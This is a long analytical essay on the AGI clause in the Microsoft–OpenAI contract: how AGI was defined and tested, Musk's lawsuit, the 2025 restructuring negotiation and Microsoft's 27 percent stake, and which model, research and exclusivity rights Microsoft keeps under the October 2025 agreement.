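A system that could prove famous theorems but not run a payroll, calm an angry customer or manage a project would fail the 2019 definition by any method of counting, since mathematicians do a tiny part of the world's paid work. The definition does not take difficulty into account, although many people would find such a system more impressive than one that replaced bookkeepers. The system would probably fail the profit test too, because theorems rarely earn their discoverers much money, unless the same ability let it design drugs or computer chips that OpenAI could sell.

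The opposite case is a narrow but very profitable product. Suppose OpenAI built an advertising system that earned $20 billion a year in profit and could do nothing else. It would clearly fail the 2019 definition, but its forecast profits over five years would be $100 billion, so it could qualify as Sufficient AGI. If meeting the profit test alone was enough, Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights because of a system that hardly anyone would call generally intelligent. Microsoft could have guarded against this by using its say over the methodology to insist on a method that considered only general-purpose systems.

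A third difficulty is how to apply the definition to many AI agents working together. A program could assign jobs to a hundred agents, each good at one kind of work and poor at the rest. The group could then outperform humans at most work even though no single agent did. The contract uses "a system" where the Charter uses "systems", but this gave Microsoft only a weak argument that each agent had to meet the definition alone. Engineers routinely call a network of cooperating programs a system, and courts do not usually let a singular noun decide a contract's meaning when the contract's purpose supports a different reading.

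OpenAI would have gained little from winning that argument. If each of the hundred agents was pre-AGI technology, Microsoft already had a licence to all of them. It would have lost only the combined system, and its engineers could have tried to write their own program to assign the jobs. For the clause to matter, OpenAI would have needed to show that the licence excluded the parts of an AGI as well as the whole.

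The profit test more readily allows several AI systems to be counted together. The Information's sentence refers to "systems", so OpenAI could perhaps have added up the expected profits of everything it sold. The test would then have measured the company's prospects, and a successful enough software business could have passed it without a major advance in AI.

### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

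The 2019 definition first came up in court when Musk, who was not a party to the contract, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model he believed OpenAI was developing, because he thought the case for calling it AGI was even stronger.

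Musk argued that GPT-4 was better at reasoning than average humans, citing mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, the graduate school admissions test. It had also scored 77 percent on an exam for advanced sommeliers.

These results were remarkable in 2023, but they do not fit the contract's definition well. A lawyer's work includes interviewing clients, finding out what happened and following a case for months, and the bar exam tests little of this. GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time, so it was hard to call highly autonomous. Musk's complaint also describes AGI more loosely, as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". GPT-4 came much closer to fitting that description than to outperforming people at most paid work. If The Information's account of the 2023 agreement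 is right, GPT-4 would also have needed to be able to generate about $100 billion, which the complaint did not address.

Musk had a better argument about who should decide. Under the licence the decision belonged to OpenAI's board, most of whose members had just left after the attempt to remove Altman. Musk alleged that the new directors lacked expertise in AI and were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He offered little proof that anyone had intended this. But OpenAI's business depended on Microsoft, so its board, unlike a court, had a reason to avoid the question.

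A court would still have struggled to give Musk what he asked for. He had not signed the licence, and he was asking a judge to limit Microsoft's rights without naming Microsoft as a defendant in this suit, so it was not there to defend them. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024), and portrayed Musk as a former backer who wanted help for his own AI company, xAI.

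By the federal trial in 2026, the issue had almost disappeared. The Information reported that AGI was ever-present at the trial but was not discussed directly, and that the judge had told jurors "this isn't a technical case". The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to consider whether GPT-4 met the definition.

### The strongest models of late 2026

According to Reuters, Altman said in a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", but that people had not really noticed and it had not changed the world much. This was not a formal declaration under the contract, and it is hard to reconcile with the contract's definition, because people would probably notice a system that did most paid work better than they did, even if employers were slow to adopt it. Altman was more likely using the term in a looser sense, as Musk had.

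Nadella has dismissed claims of AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed that the real test is whether the world economy grows by 10 percent a year. It has been growing at roughly 3 percent, so no system has come close to passing. Nadella's test was never part of the published definition. It is stricter because companies could take years to reorganize around a system that already outperformed their staff, and growth might stay at its usual rate in the meantime.

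Reuters wrote earlier in 2026 that even Altman admitted AI was still poor at complex reasoning and at learning. Models have since become much better at complex reasoning, but even the strongest models of December 2026 do not meet the 2019 definition if it is read literally, mainly because so much paid work is physical or needs a person to be present. If "work" meant only what people do at a computer, they would come much closer, and whether they met the definition would depend on how often they could finish a whole job to a professional standard without help, which exam scores do not measure. A board that wanted to declare AGI could make a respectable case by counting computer tasks, but only a weak one by counting occupations across the whole economy.

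Outsiders can observe adoption more easily than ability, but adoption is an unreliable guide to ability. Reuters asks whether anyone can measure a system's performance without deploying it, or when legal or ethical concerns slow its use. A hospital may leave a capable system idle because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes. A law firm may use AI in every department and still have its staff check each document. OpenAI's sales show that customers find its models useful, but many are paying for help with a job that a person still does.

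The profit test gives a less obvious result. Reuters reports that investors valued OpenAI at $840 billion in early 2026. They would hardly have paid so much unless they expected profits far above $100 billion over the company's life. That valuation cannot show that any existing model is Sufficient AGI, because investors were also paying for systems that OpenAI had not yet built. OpenAI's board could still have cited the valuation as evidence that the company's systems could generate the required amount.

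Since April 2026, none of Microsoft's known rights have depended on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, but an investment by Amazon might. According to Reuters, The Information reported that a large contribution by Amazon to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, OpenAI has included an AGI condition in an agreement with another partner, and that agreement's definition of AGI is not public.

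### The "Five Levels" paper

OpenAI's research on measuring progress reportedly complicated its talks with Microsoft. The company had prepared a paper, known as "Five Levels", but did not release it.

Such a paper could cause trouble because anything OpenAI published about where its models stood could have become evidence in a dispute over the AGI clause. A scale with several levels suits researchers, because AI systems improve gradually and are better at some things than others, but the clause needed a single threshold dividing Microsoft's rights from OpenAI's. A low rating would have helped Microsoft resist an early declaration of AGI, while a high one would have helped OpenAI justify it. OpenAI also could not know which rating it would later want to defend.

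According to The Decoder, one possible compromise the negotiators considered was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence (ASI), a term for AI that far exceeds human ability. This would have favoured Microsoft by postponing the dispute, probably by years, but it would not have made the test any clearer. Altman's examples of superintelligence include a system that would make a better US president than a human, and Reuters calls that definition "woolly" too.

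## What each side could threaten in the 2025 negotiation

By 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI could each block something the other badly wanted. Microsoft could refuse to approve OpenAI's plan to replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. OpenAI's board could declare AGI and withhold the company's newest models from Microsoft. The companies negotiated for nearly a year. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) described the talks as the main obstacle to OpenAI's restructuring.

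Internal documents and sworn testimony establish that Microsoft had a veto. What OpenAI threatened is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters during the talks.

### Where Microsoft's veto came from

GeekWire found Microsoft's right over "Major Decisions" in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, a month before the companies announced their first deal. OpenAI's for-profit arm was then a partnership, and its investors were limited partners, meaning they put in money but did not run the business.

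According to Lopatto, Wetter testified that every limited partner had this right, not just Microsoft. But each partner's consent counted in proportion to the money it had contributed, so a partner that had contributed 1 percent had almost no influence. With its 85 percent in 2019, Microsoft could block any restructuring, and the other investors could not block one that it supported.

At the trial in May 2026, Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft had contributed 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm "at one point in time". GeekWire, which reported the statement, did not say when that was. The figure may date from after January 2023, when Microsoft's investment commitments reached $13 billion, so it does not contradict the 85 percent for 2019. Neither figure measures Microsoft's share in 2025, when newer investors had also put money in. Microsoft kept its veto as long as its share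 stayed above half.

By the time of the 2023 investment, OpenAI had replaced the partnership with OpenAI Global, LLC, according to a January 2026 court order in Musk's case, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. The approval right evidently carried over, since Wetter said in a deposition that it covered turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, but that record understates the veto's power. A company is unlikely to submit a plan that it expects its largest investor to reject, so a veto has most of its effect before anyone makes a formal request. In 2025, the companies were negotiating what OpenAI would have to give Microsoft in return for its consent.

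### Why Microsoft could afford to wait

OpenAI announced on 27 December 2024 that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, a plan it called "Project Watershed" internally. Altman had shared earlier restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, but this time OpenAI had a deadline, because a funding round led by SoftBank depended on the recapitalization closing by the end of 2025.

Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* puts the funding round at $40 billion. GeekWire reports that the funding could not proceed without the recapitalization. Nolan writes that the October deal gave OpenAI access to the "full funding" investors had promised, which suggests some of the money had already arrived. Losing the rest would still have hurt OpenAI, which was making heavy losses.

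Microsoft had no comparable deadline. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks if the companies could not agree on issues such as the size of its stake. It would then rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, according to Reuters' *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (2025). The newspaper's unnamed sources said Microsoft would accept only an offer at least as good as its current terms, according to Techzine's *Microsoft ready to abandon negotiations with OpenAI over billion-dollar alliance*.

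These sources knew Microsoft's plans and may have wanted the company to sound patient. But the threat was believable, because Microsoft only had to stick with its existing contract. It would have kept collecting a share of OpenAI's revenue, and the limit on the return from its largest investment was rising by 20 percent every January.

Microsoft also stood to lose if it refused to let OpenAI restructure. Wetter testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue by March 2025, which was less than Microsoft had committed to invest. Microsoft was also earning money by renting servers to OpenAI, which could not keep paying for them unless it raised money. So Microsoft had good reason to agree eventually, but it could wait longer than OpenAI could.

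On 11 September 2025, the companies signed a memorandum of understanding and gave themselves 45 days, or until 26 October, to settle the final terms. The court order describes the memorandum as nonbinding, so either company could still have withdrawn. The deal closed on 28 October, about nine weeks before the deadline for the SoftBank-led funding.

OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fortune reported on the day of the closing that the Delaware attorney general had issued a "statement of no objection". The California attorney general said his office would not oppose the plan in court, after winning concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

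### The threat of an early declaration

Nolan writes that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, based on one high-performing model, but cites no source. The Decoder, summarizing The Information's reporting during the talks, wrote that OpenAI had so far refused to drop the clause. GeekWire's history of the partnership mentions no plan by OpenAI's board to declare AGI. The public evidence shows that OpenAI held on to its power to declare AGI and suggests that Microsoft feared this power, but it does not show that the board ever prepared to use it.

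OpenAI could put pressure on Microsoft without intending to. Whenever Altman suggested in public that AGI was close, he gave Microsoft a reason to take the clause more seriously. He had other reasons to say this, such as attracting investors and researchers, so his remarks are weak evidence of a deliberate threat.

A coding agent, a program that writes and tests software with little supervision, would have been a natural basis for an early declaration because programmers are well paid and it is fairly easy to check whether code works. But an agent that outperformed every programmer and could do nothing else would not have met the 2019 definition. In the imaginary town of 100 workers from earlier, programming makes up 20 percent of the tasks and 21 percent of the pay.

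OpenAI could have replied that such an agent would soon write software to do the bookkeepers' work as well, but that would have been a forecast about later systems, and the definition covers what a system does now. Microsoft could have argued in court that OpenAI was declaring AGI in bad faith to improve its position in the talks. OpenAI's own lawyers had also called Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he claimed that GPT-4 was AGI, "frivolous".

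An early AGI declaration would also have worked against OpenAI's main aim, restructuring. No published account describes the Major Decisions right as depending on AGI, so Microsoft would probably have kept it. OpenAI could have withheld its next model, but it would still have needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Microsoft would have had strong reasons to refuse, and the funding deadline would probably have passed while the companies were in court.

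OpenAI's threat to invoke the clause would have been more believable if the talks had failed. OpenAI would then have had less to lose by angering Microsoft, and it would have had until 2030 to build a system that met the definition. The clause therefore made it riskier for Microsoft to go without a deal. Microsoft could wait for OpenAI to need money, but OpenAI's models would keep improving in the meantime.

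### The antitrust threat

In the same week as the Financial Times story, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. They might ask federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations and run a public campaign, according to Reuters' *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. Thurrott quotes the Journal as saying that the executives saw this as a "nuclear option", and that Microsoft was asking for a larger stake than OpenAI would give. The Journal's anonymous sources described discussions rather than a decision.

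Regulators might well have taken an interest in a complaint from OpenAI, because Microsoft's exclusive licence and its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing made it harder for rival cloud companies to do business with OpenAI. But OpenAI had accepted those terms in return for billions of dollars, and a federal review would probably have lasted well beyond the end of 2025. A complaint could have caused Microsoft years of trouble without getting OpenAI its restructuring on time.

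Unlike a declaration of AGI, an antitrust complaint would not have required OpenAI to prove anything about its models. Either would have damaged OpenAI's relations with Microsoft, whose approval it needed.

Each of the June stories made one of the companies look ready for a fight. People on both sides had reason to give that impression during a negotiation, so the stories are only modest evidence of what either company would have done.

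### How the companies set Microsoft's stake

The companies had to agree on how many ordinary shares Microsoft would receive in exchange for its capped rights to OpenAI's profits. The court order gives the profit cap for each of the three main investments.

| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
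| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

These limits add up to Microsoft's $92 billion target return. California Insider applied the annual increase to the whole amount, which gives about $110 billion for 2025. The court order applies it only to the $60 billion limit from 2023, which gives $104 billion. The order is probably more reliable because it ties each limit to a particular investment. Microsoft also invested $750 million in late 2024, for which the order gives no limit.

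Because the value of Microsoft's rights was capped, they made up a smaller share of OpenAI as the company became more valuable. If the rights were worth $50 billion, for example, they would be half of a $100 billion company but only a tenth of a $500 billion one. Microsoft could therefore argue for a larger stake if OpenAI's valuation was low, and OpenAI could argue for a smaller one if it was high.

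The two companies' banks differed in this way. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth between $122 billion and $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion, about twice the top of Morgan Stanley's range. GeekWire took these figures from court filings but does not explain how either bank reached them.

The companies had discussed stakes of between 20 and 49 percent, according to unnamed Financial Times sources cited in Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*. The September memorandum set the figure at 32.5 percent. A stake of that size was worth $40 billion to $58 billion at Morgan Stanley's valuations, and about $115 billion at Goldman Sachs's. By the estimate of OpenAI's bank, the stake was worth more than the maximum Microsoft could then have received under the old limits. However, those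 limits would have kept rising, and Microsoft was giving up some of its contractual rights.

#### From 32.5 percent to 27 percent

Microsoft's stake then shrank through dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares to others. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 shares and Microsoft held 325 of them. If OpenAI issued 204 new shares to other investors, Microsoft's 325 shares would be 27 percent of the new total of 1,204.

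GeekWire attributes the dilution to the SoftBank round, but Microsoft and OpenAI's announcement refers to "recent funding rounds." The arithmetic supports more than one round. Techzine valued OpenAI at $300 billion in June 2025. If that figure included the $40 billion from the SoftBank round, the money would have bought about 13 percent of the company. New shares had to make up about 17 percent of the total for Microsoft's stake to fall from 32.5 to 27 percent.

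The companies describe the final stake as "roughly 27 percent on an as-converted diluted basis". "As-converted" means the calculation assumes holders have already exchanged any securities they can convert into ordinary shares. "Diluted" means it also includes shares that people are entitled to receive later, such as those promised to employees.

Suppose a company has 600 ordinary shares, an investor whose securities convert into 270 more, and employees with options to buy another 130. On an as-converted diluted basis, the investor owns 270 of 1,000 shares, or 27 percent. Excluding the employees' options, the same holding would be 270 of 870 shares, or about 31 percent. Microsoft's 27 percent measures its economic interest, not its voting power.

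#### What the stake was worth

At a $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI was worth $135 billion, nearly ten times what Microsoft had invested. Altman said in his deposition that $500 billion was the "willing buyer-willing seller market price" and that he would not argue with it.

The valuation was also far above either bank's estimate. A company's valuation usually comes from the price investors pay for a small portion of its shares, so Microsoft could not necessarily have sold its whole stake at that price. The $135 billion is still a useful comparison with the old terms. In the court order's account of those terms, the limit on Microsoft's returns would not have reached that amount until January 2027, and Microsoft could have received the money only if OpenAI became very profitable. Ordinary shares had no limit, and Microsoft could eventually sell them even if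 OpenAI was still losing money.

### Whether the AGI clause gave OpenAI bargaining power

Microsoft clearly wanted protection from the clause, and the October agreement gave it some through the expert panel and post-AGI licence. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had given up its cloud exclusivity for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". Microsoft would not have made that trade if it had thought OpenAI could never use the clause.

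But Microsoft does not seem to have given up very much. Kerravala called the loss of cloud exclusivity a "major concession", but he added that Microsoft had been struggling to supply the computing that OpenAI needed. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment also made up for some of the loss. Microsoft kept its right to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, according to unnamed sources in *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*, although OpenAI could now pay some of it later. If OpenAI had been able to cut Microsoft off within a year or two, we would expect it to have won a lower revenue share or a much smaller Microsoft stake.

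This comparison is limited because nobody outside the talks knows what Microsoft would have demanded without the clause. It might have held out for close to 49 percent. The agreed 32.5 percent is slightly below the middle of the reported range, which is consistent with OpenAI having some bargaining power. But that power may not have come from the clause, because OpenAI also had Goldman Sachs's valuation and a possible antitrust complaint on its side.

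Even if uncertainty about the AGI clause made an early declaration by OpenAI unlikely, removing the clause could still be worth money to Microsoft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Microsoft expected to lose $100 billion if it could no longer get OpenAI's new models. If it saw a 5 percent chance of a declaration that would hold up in court, it could reasonably have given up about $5 billion to remove the risk. At a 30 percent chance, the figure would be $30 billion.

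Most plausibly, OpenAI could not have used the clause to its advantage in 2025, but Microsoft was worried about what might happen before 2030. Microsoft's veto was more powerful than the clause because Microsoft only had to withhold consent, and OpenAI needed an answer within months. To use the clause, OpenAI would have had to make a disputed claim about its technology and probably defend it in court.

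Microsoft's shareholders seem to have liked the outcome. Its shares rose about 2 percent on the day, adding roughly $80 billion to the value of a company worth around $4 trillion. This is weak evidence about the clause, since investors were reacting to the whole deal and Microsoft was due to report earnings the next day.

OpenAI kept part of the clause. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its revenue share would still end if the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it.

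## What Microsoft could use under the October 2025 agreement

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its revenue share and its access to OpenAI's research methods once the expert panel verified AGI. It could still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI made after reaching AGI.

The agreement is not public. Microsoft's (2025) securities filing of 29 October attached a press release, an investor presentation and the companies' short blog post about the deal, but not the contract. The blog post is therefore the main source for what Microsoft could use, and some of its sentences are hard to interpret. Nadella clarified a few of them in remarks to investors and interviewers.

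Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue share and its exclusivity on OpenAI's API would last through 2030. The October deal extended only the rights to models and products. In exchange, OpenAI committed to buy Azure services and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The terms lasted six months, and OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in February 2026 that the terms still applied.

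### Models and products

Microsoft's main gain was continued access to new models after OpenAI reached AGI. In the earlier example, the 2019 terms let Microsoft use Model A but not Model B, the AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, it could use both until the end of 2032, unless OpenAI kept Model B for internal use.

Microsoft could also change the models. Nadella told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that Microsoft had a frontier-class model it could "use and innovate on with full flexibility", and that it would train OpenAI's GPT models further on its own data. His example was an agent for Excel. Microsoft was building a GPT model into the spreadsheet program and teaching it to work with formulas, so that it could find and correct its own mistakes. An outside developer might have a model guess the spreadsheet's contents from a picture.

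Microsoft seems to have been limited in what it could pass on to its customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from 2026, Nadella agreed that customers could customize models deeply only if they used models Microsoft had built itself. He said Microsoft wanted models with a "clean lineage" that it could license to other companies. This suggests Microsoft could not give customers their own copies of OpenAI's weights, although neither company has said so.

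Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models came "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what these guardrails were or who would decide whether they were appropriate. The guardrails could have been modest, such as a duty to keep the weights on secure servers and test a model before putting it into Copilot. They could also have let OpenAI supply a version with some abilities removed. If OpenAI alone could set the guardrails, Microsoft's rights were much weaker than they sounded.

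#### Hardware

The agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. When an interviewer on the podcast asked Nadella whether this was the only OpenAI IP that Microsoft lacked, he answered, "That's it."

Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's data-centre hardware, including its AI chip design programme. Nadella said Microsoft had access to "all of it" and planned to build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI first, then extend them for Microsoft's own use. So if OpenAI designed a server chip and a voice assistant for the home, Microsoft could use the chip's design but not the assistant's. It could still license the model that generated the assistant's answers, as long as the model was not part of the excluded hardware.

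### Research IP

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research IP were due to end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". An example would be a secret way of choosing training data that let a model learn the same skills from half as much text. Research IP also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment or research.

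The companies then listed what research IP did not include:

- a model's architecture, meaning the design of its network
- its weights
- inference code, which runs a finished model
- fine-tuning code, which trains a finished model further for a particular use
- IP related to data-centre hardware and software

Microsoft kept rights to both kinds of IP, on different terms. In the text that Microsoft and OpenAI published, the list of what research IP excludes ends with the statement that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". The list is easy to misread as things Microsoft was not allowed to have. Lockwood, summarizing the deal, called the terms unclear and asked whether Microsoft kept both kinds of IP. Leaving the weights out of research IP favoured Microsoft, because verification would end only its rights to research IP.

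Microsoft would therefore keep the weights of OpenAI's released models after verification, and any account in which it loses them is wrong. The Decoder correctly described architectures and weights as exceptions to which Microsoft still had rights. Nolan also wrote that Microsoft would keep these details for OpenAI's production models until 2032, but added that it would not have the weights of any models considered "research". That seems to conflict with the announcement, because internal models were research IP, to which Microsoft had rights until verification or the end of 2030.

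The division roughly separates what a company needs to use a model from what it needs to make the next one. With the architecture, weights and inference code, Microsoft could run a finished model on its own servers, and with the fine-tuning code it could adapt the model to new tasks. It would lose the methods OpenAI had used to train the model. The companies did not mention the original training code, which would probably have counted as research IP because it contains many of those methods.

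It is also unclear how completely Microsoft would have had to stop using the research. Suppose it had trained its own model in 2026 with a confidential OpenAI technique, and the panel had verified AGI a year later. Microsoft presumably could not have used the technique on a new model, but the companies did not say whether it could have kept selling the old one. Microsoft's engineers would also have remembered what they had learned, so the cutoff would have mattered most for methods OpenAI developed afterwards.

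### Exclusive rights and the Azure API

The companies announced that Microsoft would keep exclusive IP rights and Azure exclusivity "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". They probably meant until the panel verified AGI, as they specified for the research rights and the revenue share.

On an earnings call the day after the announcement, Nadella told investors that the revenue share, the exclusive IP rights and the API exclusivity would "continue until AGI or through 2030" (Microsoft, 2025). He almost certainly meant whichever came first, since Microsoft's existing contract already ran through 2030. This end date isn't clear from the announcement alone, which suggests that Microsoft's exclusivity could have lasted indefinitely if OpenAI never reached AGI.

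Some accounts of the deal missed this date. In *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, Edwards (2025) wrote that the deal extended "the exclusive partnership through 2032", but only the licence to models and products lasted that long. In 2031 and 2032 the licence would have been non-exclusive even if AGI had not arrived, and OpenAI could have offered similar rights to Amazon or Google.

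An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. OpenAI had to run this service on Azure, but Nadella explained on the podcast that it could run ChatGPT on any company's servers because ChatGPT was a finished product.

Products that OpenAI developed jointly with other companies were harder to classify. According to the announcement, joint API products had to run on Azure, but other joint products could run on any cloud. An interviewer asked Nadella about a case in which OpenAI and Salesforce trained a model together and ran it on Amazon's cloud without using the API. Nadella replied that "any custom agreement like that" would have to come to Azure. His answer gives Microsoft more than the announcement does, and Microsoft and OpenAI could easily have disagreed about such a product.

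The agreement also made two exceptions to Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI could offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. It could also release open-weight models if they met "requisite capability criteria", which the companies did not publish. Anyone with enough computing power could download the weights and run such a model without paying Microsoft, so the criteria presumably capped the models' capability to stop OpenAI from giving away its best ones.

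### The revenue share

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI or, according to Nadella, through 2030. The companies also said that OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period, but they did not give a schedule.

The delay makes it harder to tell how much money verification would have saved OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $4 billion on one year's sales and could pay half of it later. If the panel had verified AGI before the second payment, OpenAI would no longer have owed a share of new sales, but it would probably still have owed the remaining $2 billion because it had made those sales while the revenue share was in force.

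The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* argued that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, partly to regain control of its IP. The October terms weakened this incentive, since a declaration could no longer stop Microsoft from using the models OpenAI released. But by declaring AGI, OpenAI could still have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusivity, and protected its newest research.

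### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The October agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Later reporting suggests that the earlier restriction covered more than the use of OpenAI's research. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the old contract had barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, and The Decoder wrote that the restriction would have lasted until 2030.

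Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. In early November 2025 he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team and said Microsoft could now pursue superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI. He expected Microsoft to need several years before it was fully developing models at the frontier.

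Microsoft's own models were still far behind the leading ones. Nadella said the company had trained its recent text model on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and called it "a very small model". The model had entered a public chatbot ranking at around 13th place, and one of his interviewers said it had since fallen to 36th. The old cap may have been one reason the model was small. Another, according to Nadella, was that he did not want to spend computing power duplicating GPT models that Microsoft could already use.

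OpenAI's technology could also help Microsoft catch up. Nadella told Stratechery in 2026 that Microsoft built its new models without copying others, but got some of its performance gains at the very end by distilling from OpenAI's models, which means training on their outputs. When the interviewer remarked that Microsoft had this access for a limited time, Nadella replied that five years of it remained.

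### The compute thresholds

If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds". The companies said only that these thresholds were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". They did not apply to models Microsoft developed without OpenAI's IP.

TechRepublic reported that Microsoft "must stay within" the thresholds, which implies a hard limit. This is a natural reading, but the announcement does not say what would happen if Microsoft passed one. Microsoft might have had to stop training, ask for OpenAI's consent or pay an extra fee. It might also have been allowed to continue if it removed OpenAI's technology from the model, which would be difficult once training had begun.

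It is also unclear whether the thresholds limited computing speed or the total computation used in training. The October announcement refers to the "size of systems", which could mean either. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the earlier cap was in FLOPS, or calculations per second, and described this as a rough approximation of the total computing power used in training. A system of 10,000 chips running for 200 days does as many calculations as 20,000 identical chips running for 100 days, so a limit on the total would treat them the same. A limit on speed would allow Microsoft to train a larger model by running a smaller system for longer.

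How soon the thresholds would have restricted Microsoft depends on the missing numbers. Nadella said on the podcast that Microsoft had until then increased the training capacity for OpenAI's models tenfold every 18 months. If Microsoft's own training systems matched the size of the leading ones in October 2025 and grew at that rate, they would reach a threshold ten times that size in April 2027 and one a hundred times that size in October 2028. Both dates fall well before Microsoft's licence ends, so a limit that looked generous in 2025 could have become a serious obstacle unless it rose over time.

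The thresholds applied until AGI was "declared", whereas Microsoft's research rights lasted until the panel verified it. Taken literally, this would have let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential methods in models of any size between the declaration and its verification. OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted that just as it reached AGI, so the contract may be worded more carefully than the announcement. The companies did not say whether the thresholds would return if the panel rejected the declaration.

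### Three possible dates for AGI

The table shows what would have happened to each right if the October terms had stayed in force. It uses the 2030 end date that Nadella gave investors and assumes that OpenAI declared AGI shortly before the panel verified it.

| Term | AGI verified in mid-2027 | AGI verified in 2031 | AGI never verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of released models and products | Through 2032; guardrails on post-AGI models | Through 2032; guardrails on post-AGI models | Through 2032 |
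| Research IP, including internal models | Ends in mid-2027 | Ends after 2030 | Ends after 2030 |
| Exclusive IP rights and Azure API exclusivity | End in mid-2027 | End after 2030 | End after 2030 |
| Revenue share on new sales | Ends in mid-2027 | Ends after 2030 | Ends after 2030 |
| Compute thresholds | End at the declaration | End at the declaration | No published end date |

Microsoft would have lost three and a half years of exclusivity, research access and revenue share if AGI had been verified in mid-2027. If OpenAI's sales had averaged $20 billion a year over that time, for example, Microsoft's 20 percent share would have been $14 billion.

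Verifying AGI in 2031 would have changed little, because Microsoft's exclusivity, research rights and revenue share would already have expired and its right to use OpenAI's models did not depend on AGI. A declaration would only have removed the compute thresholds and added guardrails to later models. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to reach AGI before the end of 2030 but almost none, under the known terms, to declare it afterwards.

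Microsoft seems to have expected its rights to last their full term. On the October earnings call, an analyst asked Nadella whether AGI could weaken the company's position. He answered that he did not think AGI as the contract defined it would "ever" be achieved "anytime soon", because AI would remain much better at some tasks than at others. He had reason to reassure investors, but his answer is consistent with the agreement he had just signed. Microsoft had agreed to lose several valuable rights at AGI, which was a small concession if AGI was unlikely before 2031.

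In all three cases, Microsoft's licence to the models would have ended after 2032. To keep running products such as Copilot, it would then have needed a new agreement with OpenAI, a different supplier, or good enough models of its own.

### A model that OpenAI never releases

The three cases don't cover models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI trained a model far better than anything it sold and used it only for its own AI research. The model would have been research IP because OpenAI intended it only for internal use.

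Microsoft would have had rights to this model until the panel verified AGI, or until the end of 2030. Those rights would have been of little use without a copy of the model, and the companies did not say whether OpenAI had to hand over the weights of an internal model, or how soon. If Nolan's account is based on more than the announcement, Microsoft would never have received the weights.

If OpenAI had declared AGI based on this model and the panel had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model. It would still have had a licence to post-AGI models, but only to those that OpenAI did not reserve for internal use. OpenAI could have kept the original model for its own research and released a smaller, weaker one trained on its outputs. Microsoft could then have used the weaker model through 2032.

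The natural reading of the announcement is that internal models were research IP, including their weights. The announcement does list weights among the things that are not research IP, but it introduces that list with the words "Beyond that", immediately after naming internal models as research IP, which suggests that the list applied to everything else. It would also make little sense to leave out the weights, since they are most of what makes a model useful. Microsoft could still have argued from the list that it kept the weights of every model, including internal ones.

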